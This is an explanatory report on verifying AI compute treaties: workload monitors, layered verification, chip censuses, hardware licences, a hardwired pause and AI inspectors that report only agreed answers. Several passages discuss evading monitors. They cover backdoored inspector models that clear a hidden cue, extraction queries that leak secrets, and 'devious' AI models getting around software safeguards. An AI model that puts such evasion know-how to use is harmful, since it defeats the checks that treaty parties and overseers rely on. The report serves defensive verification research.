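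The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It spent less than half an hour generating answers on the test day. The monitor raised no false alarms during that period, but it was so short that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at the idle rate of one false alarm every 8.35 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,200 an hour if each of A's 10,000 chips had its own probe. A single alarm is very weak evidence for a rate, and a treaty would need evidence from far longer recordings.

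An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared software unrelated to AI, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every change to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

The approach depends heavily on the reference, the recordings that define declared work. If these leave out an activity, the monitor may raise constant alarms. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. An error in the reference can also make the monitor miss hidden training while raising no other alarms, and nobody would know that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings being made and regularly test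 the monitor with training that they run themselves.

References can also go out of date. In a small exploratory check, a reference based on about four minutes of recordings flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the run it was recorded from. Recording over several sessions helped, but the study covered only one small model on one chip. A commercial site might serve dozens of models under changing demand, and inspectors would need a reference for each kind of work. The disguises in the study also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined government's would. The results show that the signal exists and is easy to read under good conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about a data centre run by a rival.

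### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. The gateway device is a form of network tap, although the taps in their second layer intercept data between chips rather than at the edge of the site. Kimpson's probe belongs to the third layer.

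| Layer | What it adds | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed view of what a chip does, and potentially the smallest margin of error | Simple versions are common, but strong ones face unsolved problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips, but the taps, analysis methods and trusted clusters need development |
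| Analog sensors with recomputation | Physical measurements that show whether declared work adds up to what the chips did | Would fit existing chips, but needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff on any kind of breach | Ready for use, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
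| National intelligence | Evidence that a state can gather without the other side's permission | Already in use, but third parties can't easily check its findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but a plausible answer is much weaker evidence than equipment that has survived a serious attempt to defeat it.

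Several verification layers that are each unreliable can together be strong enough to deter cheating. In the payoff table for A and B, if racing alone is worth 10, deterrence requires about a 78% chance of detection. Three independent layers that each have a 40% chance of catching a breach would together reach 78% (1 − 0.6³). Their independence matters as much as their individual detection rates. Network taps and analog sensors might both depend on the same trusted cluster, so one flaw there could disable both. Whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if only a few loyal people know about the breach. Mixing technical and human evidence is therefore probably safer than adding a third sensor to two existing ones.

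More layers would also give the inspectors more power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing. They would also require several parties to approve any action where the same mechanism could shut a system down.

### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways physical access could make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras without waiting for chips that can securely report their location. They could restrict the cables between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs but still let the chips run models that answer text questions. And if A briefly let inspectors see its code, they could record what each declared workload looks like on A's own hardware, which is essentially the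 method Kimpson later tested.

In one of the few estimates of building time, Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test, in less than two years, one version of a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, and then add this processor to existing chips.

Even with access, inspectors would still need recomputation to check what the chips had computed, and Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing infrastructure for it "a tall order". Inspectors working under a hastily arranged agreement could probably verify that A's chips were still in the building and that nobody had rewired them, but they would have much more trouble verifying which model the chips were running.

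Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's attempt to combine network taps with DiFR in a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design, and ways to wipe a chip's memory. If the pilot works, it will test how recorded traffic and recomputation work together, which the separate laboratory studies could not do. But the firm is reporting on its own project, and a rack is tiny compared with a site with 100,000 chips.

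Few people work on this. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that about 40 people attended what he calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader workshop in May 2026, which covered recomputation, analog sensors and cryptographic proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

DiFR is the closest thing to a tool in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues released their software, so anyone can check whether a company is serving the open model it advertises. They tried this in a small case study of companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B. Customers have commercial reasons to want such checks, and AI companies can use them to find their own faults. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in 2025 that a bug had degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found it. Baker and colleagues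 suggest that companies volunteer for pilot programmes and that outside teams try to defeat the equipment, both of which can start before there is a treaty.

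## Undeclared chips, and chips that cannot train

Suppose the pilot systems work and developer B can check everything that A's 10,000 declared chips do. A could still train a forbidden model on another 10,000 chips it never declared, and all of B's checks would pass.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips to permitted work, getting newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Recomputation and similar techniques help only with monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips will be the first of the three tasks to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute.

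### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to account for because so few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They could also compare the number of registered chips with memory sales, since a large gap would suggest that someone was making chips in secret. If governments lost confidence in the count, they could halt production at a handful of plants.

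Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities, although it looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm.

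Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips running at the speed assumed for A's data centre could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, enough to exceed every limit in the treaty proposals they compare.

A treaty would therefore have to begin with a census of chips, based mostly on owners' declarations. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from it, because their sales records end with a buyer who no longer has them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that US export controls don't themselves provide a way to check who uses a chip after its sale, or to detect its diversion through a third country. A government that had bought smuggled chips might be reluctant to declare them, but an amnesty could persuade it to declare some that investigators would never find.

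Even a very good census would miss many chips. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. An unsigned summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the share of chips tracked under the deal at 98.5%. The untracked 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips.

### Searching for hidden sites

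Satellites can search for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

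The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column below shows how long a hidden site would take to reach that limit if its chips ran at 40% of full speed.

| Hidden site | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
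| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months |

Satellites are therefore likely to miss a site that could break MIRI's limit in a month. But the evidence for what they can detect is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

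Electricity records could help find undeclared data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. A site using 0.1 MW, however, would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A government hiding a site could also order utilities to falsify their records, or it could give the site its own generators.

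Informants are less useful for finding small sites because fewer people know about each one. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 95% if 300 people know, but about 10% if only 10 do. In a secret military programme, each person would probably be less than 1% likely to report it, since the government would choose people for their loyalty.

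Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is actively concealing it, although they say 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

MIRI's draft would make the search somewhat easier by gathering chips into monitored facilities. Any large group of chips found elsewhere would then be a breach, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that the chips had trained a model. Gathering chips would also let an operator cut the power to many of them from a single point. *The Closing Window* (2026) regards disconnecting chips as a last resort for governments that don't trust the monitoring, because it would also end the income from inference. But chips can be gathered only if their owners hand them over or inspectors find them.

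### How low a limit should be

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits on training: MIRI's draft, a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last three columns show how many of the kinds of measure identified by Koopmanschap and Barten each proposal includes.

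| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Measures for monitored chips (of 15) | Measures for new chips (of 11) | Measures for hidden chips (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 3 | 0 |

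Two of the four proposals include no way to search for hidden sites, so they would depend on accounting for every chip at the factory or on honest declarations.

MIRI's draft has by far the lowest limits. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a level developers had passed by 2022 and far below today's frontier. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, and monitor clusters starting at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. An unmonitored group of chips below that size is therefore a minor threat at first.

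Algorithmic progress would change this. If the compute needed for a model of a given ability halved each year, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ in about 6.6 years. If it fell to a third each year, that would take about 4.2 years. A cluster too small to monitor could then produce, in under three weeks, the kind of model that the draft now bans. Each time the parties lowered the limits to keep up, they would have to find smaller sites.

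Developers might also try to evade controls by spreading training over many ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that small chips are much less useful together than their combined speed suggests, and that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. If a frontier model takes around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that run used about 5 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's threshold for a ban but 50 times its threshold for monitoring.

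MIRI's draft would ban research that makes training more efficient, in order to slow algorithmic progress. One way to enforce the ban would be to have software read all prompts to AI models and their answers, and flag forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inference requires so few chips that this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would miss researchers using a secret data centre. It would also involve monitoring far more people than a limit on chips would.

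A higher limit would be easier to verify, because a violator would need a larger site, but the violator would also have less work left to reach a dangerous capability. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model helps researchers build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP might let inspectors concentrate on sites with around 100,000 chips, but a government that broke it could reach a dangerous model before its rivals had time to respond.

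### Limits built into the chips

Chips could enforce some limits themselves. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 km away, because even light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. Delaying the reply can make a chip look farther away than it is, but making it look closer would require extracting its key.

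A licence goes further, because a chip that needs one won't run without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes small security circuits spread across a chip. Each generates a random number, and a regulator signs that number to create a licence. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, which software can't change. An old licence can't be reused because the circuit generates a new number for each one. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was.

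A third design puts a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor all instructions and data passing in or out, count the FLOP, and enforce a cap. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but anyone who got past it would defeat the whole system. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. The H100 already has counters that track its FLOP, but they are designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware (its built-in software).

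Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing and hardware records, and treat electricity use as a rough sign of large clusters. If the cloud company cooperates, software can identify AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute would need some further engineering and coordination between providers.

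Counting FLOP on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in January 2027 would have its full effect between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature, and warns that chip production may become less concentrated while engineers are building these mechanisms.

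AI companies might want some of this hardware for their own reasons. According to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for built-in kill switches because he worried that "devious" AI models might get around safety measures in software. That demand could speed up the engineering, but a switch controlled by the chip's owner would not reassure a rival government. Giving the rival control would, but few governments would accept that in their own data centres.

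### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a blunter restriction. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make chips useful only for inference. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained this "hardwired pause" to Nautilus.

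The pause would last about ten years. At first, governments would register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. As inference-only chips became available, owners would phase out the old ones, so that no large stock remained that could be used to restart the race. People could keep using existing models throughout. With enough cooperation, international bodies might also run scientific preserves, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work.

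An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training uses to calculate how much each parameter contributed to a model's errors. The strictest version would build an approved model's parameters into the circuits, where no software could change them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives an existing example, the Taalas HC1, and credits it with ten times the performance of a GPU. However, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a model could not retrain it and would have to replace the chips.

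In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article on the proposal, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday base much of their case on the supply chain. An ASML machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to making everything at home, but it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new training chips, although Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one with it.

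The researchers also argue that cheating would matter only on a very large scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model. He says China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. Companies also declare their chips to the tax authorities, because they would otherwise lose large deductions. These declarations are good evidence about businesses, but a government running a secret project would not have the same reason to declare its chips.

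The economic argument is that companies could keep earning money from inference. Model-specific chips already exist but aren't very attractive, because developers replace their models so often. During a pause, a chip built around one model could stay useful for years, so companies would have more reason to make it. This approach would be much cheaper than switching data centres off. But companies that had invested in training would still lose much of what they expected to gain, and the approach would protect the developers of the approved models from new competitors. In the English version of the article, published by Mint, the three researchers accept that these developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

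They also concede that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that a breach could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient. If the compute needed fell by half every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer large machines to experiment on. Some could still look for better methods on small machines, and nobody knows how much they would find.

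Phasing out the declared chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be a small part of today's stock, but near the end of the pause it might be the most powerful training site in the world. In *AI 2040*, the monitored stock keeps growing, so a hidden cluster of a fixed size matters less each year, but a government that abandoned the deal could use the larger stock to race much faster.

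Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check that the other is pausing, but as of December 2026 neither had said so.

### Inference first, or limited training too

Until inference-only chips replace today's chips, any pause would rely on checks that today's chips aren't being used for training. Designers of these checks disagree about whether to start with a simple rule that allows only inference or to build a system that can also verify limited training.

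The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040*, favours starting by restricting compute to inference. The first option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause in training, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group regards this as a stopgap until better measures let training resume. In *AI 2040*, the tools for a deal with China would be ready in one to two years, according to the unsigned summary. It also assumes that anyone would need about ten years to build up compute that inspectors couldn't track.

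An inference-only rule is easier to check because training on many racks of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data. *AI 2040*'s verification plan would remove the fast network between racks. A rack limited to, say, 10 megabytes a second could still send the text of its answers, but it would need about 28 hours to send an update to a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Training methods that exchange updates less often could reduce the delay, so the plan would also regularly wipe the chips' memory and re-run a sample of the recorded work. A verifier could check the cables and the speed limit without seeing anyone's code or customer data.

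*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that wiping memory every few minutes would probably make training infeasible with current methods, as would recomputation strict enough to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of capacity. Developers might need at least a year to find a way around either measure, unless AI sped up the research, and governments could use that year to build better checks. Current equipment is far from able to wipe memory every few minutes. In an early test by Amodo, wiping a single rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched.

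One reason for a broader system is that some training is useful and fairly safe. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should permit runs that are small or that aim at narrow, safe tasks. Inspectors would then have to tell approved training from other kinds. An inference-only rule would stop a hospital group from adapting an old model to read scans, and companies will press harder for exceptions if a rule forbids more work of this kind.

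An inference-only rule also allows some dangerous work. Developers now improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever produced the best ones. Making the attempts is inference, so A could have its declared chips generate millions of them, smuggle out the best, and use those for training at a much smaller hidden site. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that knowing only how much of a site's compute goes to training reveals too little about covert AI development. Governments may also want to verify which models are running and what people are using them for.

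MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes one system for all these rules, which would rely mainly on network taps and on recomputing random samples in a sealed facility. The same records could show whether a site was training, whether it ran only approved models, and whether anyone was using them for forbidden purposes. Such a system would be more useful than a cap on cables, but much more sensitive material would pass through the facility, and the two sides would have to agree on far more rules before starting.

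Neither approach is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a pause agreed today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more optimistically that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. That seems plausible for a large run at a site inspectors can enter, but much less so for the small adjustments to existing models that MIRI's draft would also ban.

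Governments could reasonably start with an inference-only rule and install MIRI's network taps from the beginning. MIRI's design separates collecting evidence from judging it, so governments could add tests for approved training later without rewiring every data centre. If they began with only a cap on cables, they would have no records to test when companies asked to resume training.

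## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Network taps and logs could show whether developer A had broken a limit on training, but they would also expose its customers' messages and much of what it knows about building models. A would want its rival B to learn only whether it had complied. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this aim structured transparency, which they define as the extent to which a system enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

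With structured transparency, B gets the answer to a question that A has accepted, and the logs stay with A. B would learn nothing under secrecy. Under disclosure, B would get A's logs and could study them for any purpose, while surveillance would let B collect whatever it could, whether or not A had agreed.

Proving compliance without revealing secrets is hard because anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it as they like, and because it is difficult to reveal one fact without revealing others. A driving licence proves its holder's age but also shows everything else on the card. Similarly, a log that shows the size of A's training run may also show the settings A used. A and B could give everything to a third party, but someone would then have to monitor that party.

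Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which they explain using a letter as an example. The last column shows how each part applies to a check on A's training runs.

| Part | In a letter | In a check on A's training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the contents from the postal service | Nobody who handles or processes the logs can read them |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | B can't work out A's methods from the answer |
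| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote it | The logs really come from A's data centres |
| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it | The agreed check really ran on those logs |
| Flow governance | Only the recipient knows the combination of the safe it travels in | Neither side can change the question or reuse the logs alone |

The two kinds of privacy conflict with the two kinds of verification. The easiest way for B to check A's logs is to read them, but the more A removes from them to protect its methods, the less B can check.

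### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Nuclear inspectors face the same conflict if a treaty requires them to confirm that an object is a real warhead, because a measurement good enough to confirm this could also reveal the design. Most earlier proposals put an "information barrier" between the instrument and the inspector that shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make the equipment complicated and hard to certify. The inspector has to worry that the host rigged the instrument, and the host has to worry that the instrument stores the measurements.

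*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, describes an inspection that never records the secret design. The host sends neutrons through the item under test and through a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Detectors behind each item count the neutrons that get through. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads every detector with a "negative" of the reference warhead. If a genuine warhead would add 1,800 counts at one spot and 3,200 at another, the host preloads 3,200 and 1,800, so both spots end at 5,000. The inspector sees the same total everywhere, whatever the design. If someone has removed material from the test item, more neutrons get through at that spot, and the total might be 5,500.

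The host could try to cheat by preparing a negative made for a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must preload two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which item. If the host prepared one set for the genuine warhead and the other for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector swaps them, which spoils both images. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. With a 50% chance of passing each round, a fake would pass all five about 3% of the time.

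The 2014 results came from calculations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports a later laboratory demonstration, in which Sébastien Philippe and others compared objects without revealing their structure. A match shows only that two items are alike, so if the reference item is a fake, an identical fake will pass. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence that the reference item is genuine, which they could get by choosing it themselves from missiles in service.

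### What enclaves, shared computation and proofs cost

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and shuts out all other software. It can sign a hash of the program it is running, so that someone elsewhere can confirm it is running the agreed program. If A's logs went into an enclave, B could confirm that the agreed software had examined them, and A could confirm that this software would release only the answer.

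Enclaves can run language models with little loss of speed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that inference slowed by about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with badly configured software. Training on eight chips slowed by 10–13%. The calculations run at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between components. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the enclaves were secure.

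The security depends on trusting the manufacturer whose key signs the evidence. The Chinese government might not accept an American chip company's signature, and the US government would probably not accept a Chinese company's. Attackers can also sometimes infer secrets from a machine's timing or power use. Large models need several chips, but according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using several of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cannot yet verify the software that manages the connections between them.

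Multi-party computation protects secrets without a trusted chip by splitting each secret number into shares and giving them to different servers. For example, a participant could hide the number 7 by giving one server 9 and the other 8, which add up to 17, with only the last digit of the total counting. Neither share reveals anything by itself. The servers calculate with the shares and combine only their final results, so nobody sees the inputs unless the servers pool their shares.

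The servers have to exchange a lot of data and use up specially prepared random numbers. *FuseFSS* (2026) needed 10.6 seconds and 160 GB of prepared material to run Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on a 64-token input. Increasing the input from 32 to 64 tokens added 51 GB. At that rate, reading a million tokens of logs would require about 1.6 petabytes. The method also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, which rival governments may not do.

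A zero-knowledge proof would let A prove a result without showing the data, but A would have to do most of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B and about 2 seconds to verify it. The paper's own method checks random parts of the calculation and takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's parameters and internal values, so A would reveal a little of what it wants to hide.

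*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how well a finished model performs. Party A commits to the model's parameters before party B chooses the test questions, so A can't adapt the model to them. A then proves the model's score on those questions. For a 13-billion-parameter model, generating the proof took 131 seconds and verifying it took less than half a second, although these times cover only the main operations.

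This could help with one of the bargaining problems Fearon described, in which A is ahead but can't prove it without revealing how. A could prove that an unreleased model scores well on questions B has chosen, and a weaker developer couldn't produce the same proof. The protocol requires B to know the model's architecture, which A might also want to protect, and frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Still, it seems a promising use of cryptography between rivals, because A would have a reason to cooperate.

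It would not show whether A had trained a model above an agreed limit. Proving a whole training run means proving every step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Even a fast proof would cover only the runs that A admitted to.

### An inspector that forgets what it saw

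Suppose A and B have agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later B asks whether A has complied. They could use an AI inspector, a system that examines confidential material and reports only agreed findings. It could read A's logs, code and emails in whatever form A keeps them, which is very difficult to do with the cryptographic methods.

In Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring, the two sides jointly hire an inspector and specify its questions. The inspector reviews all of the inspected side's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both sides a report with its conclusions and how satisfied it is that it had good access and that nobody tried to distort the result. The operators delete the data from the inspector's servers.

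*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model could act as the trusted third party that cryptographic protocols are designed to make unnecessary. The parties would agree on the model, its instructions, what it can read and what it can output. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only YES or NO. For A and B, the permitted answers could be "yes", "no" and "access insufficient".

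Suppose the inspector finds that A's largest training run used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the limit, but that 14 days of logs are missing. At 40% of full speed, A's 10,000 chips could have performed another 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If A used those days to continue its largest run, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the limit. The inspector asks for the missing records. If they show that the chips were serving customers, it reports that A has trained no model above the limit. If they show that the run continued for the whole period, it reports that A has trained a model above the limit. If A can't produce the records, it reports "access insufficient". The operators erase the inspector after it reports.

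If the inspector could not answer "access insufficient", it would have to treat missing records as proof of either innocence or guilt. But if A had broken the limit, A would much prefer "access insufficient" to "yes", so the agreement would need to attach a consequence to that answer, such as a prompt visit by human inspectors.

### Whether both sides could trust it

The inspector has to be competent. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. That model is old, and current ones would probably do much better. But even Gemini 1.5 Flash was more likely to write correct code for the check than to do the check correctly itself. An inspector could likewise write a program to add up the compute in A's logs, and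 use its own judgement only for material that no simple program can interpret.

A commenter on MIRI's verification proposal worried that AI inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating party could persuade the other side to disregard them.

Both sides also have to trust the inspector's training. Its developer could have given it a backdoor, so that it clears anyone who uses a hidden cue. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors, but they don't show that such a check would find a well-hidden one. If A and B chose an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, both could study it. But A could also test records on a copy until some fooled the model, as it could with a mediator whose code is public.

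It might be better for B to supply the inspector. A's main fear would be that B's model would leak A's secrets, but a model that can give only three answers can't leak much. A would still risk a false "yes", so the agreement could let A run its own inspector on the same records and call in human inspectors if the two disagreed. B would also have to protect its model from A, perhaps with an enclave.

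An answer chosen from three options reveals at most about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. B can learn more by asking repeatedly. If B could ask about any limit, seven yes-or-no answers would place A's largest run in one of 128 size ranges. The agreement should therefore fix the questions and how often B can ask them. It should also fix when each answer arrives, because a long delay might suggest that the inspector had found something complicated.

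Some questions need a longer answer, and language models don't reliably protect confidential information without added defences. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that runs models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave on an H100. It performed three tasks, including answering questions about a confidential document without revealing details that the owner had marked as sensitive. When queries were designed to extract those details, the undefended models revealed some of them in 49–100% of answers.

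Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries, had a second model check each answer, and rewrote any that revealed too much. Leaks fell to about 5% or less. Generating an answer about the document took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, when needed, took 29.4 seconds.

That would still be too many leaks for a treaty. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret, B would have a 63% chance of learning at least one from 100 answers. The researchers may also have missed some paraphrased secrets, because they searched for them with Qwen3-8B, the same model that had checked the answers, and it could have overlooked the same leak twice. Their counts of word-for-word leaks don't have this weakness, because they came from simple text matching.

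Information could also leak from the inspector to A. If A hosts the machine, A might see which records the machine opens and infer what the inspector suspects. In the database search task, the prototype guarded against this by reading every record in the same order for every question, which cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But this takes longer as the database grows, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical above 100,000 records. A large laboratory's logs would probably exceed that.

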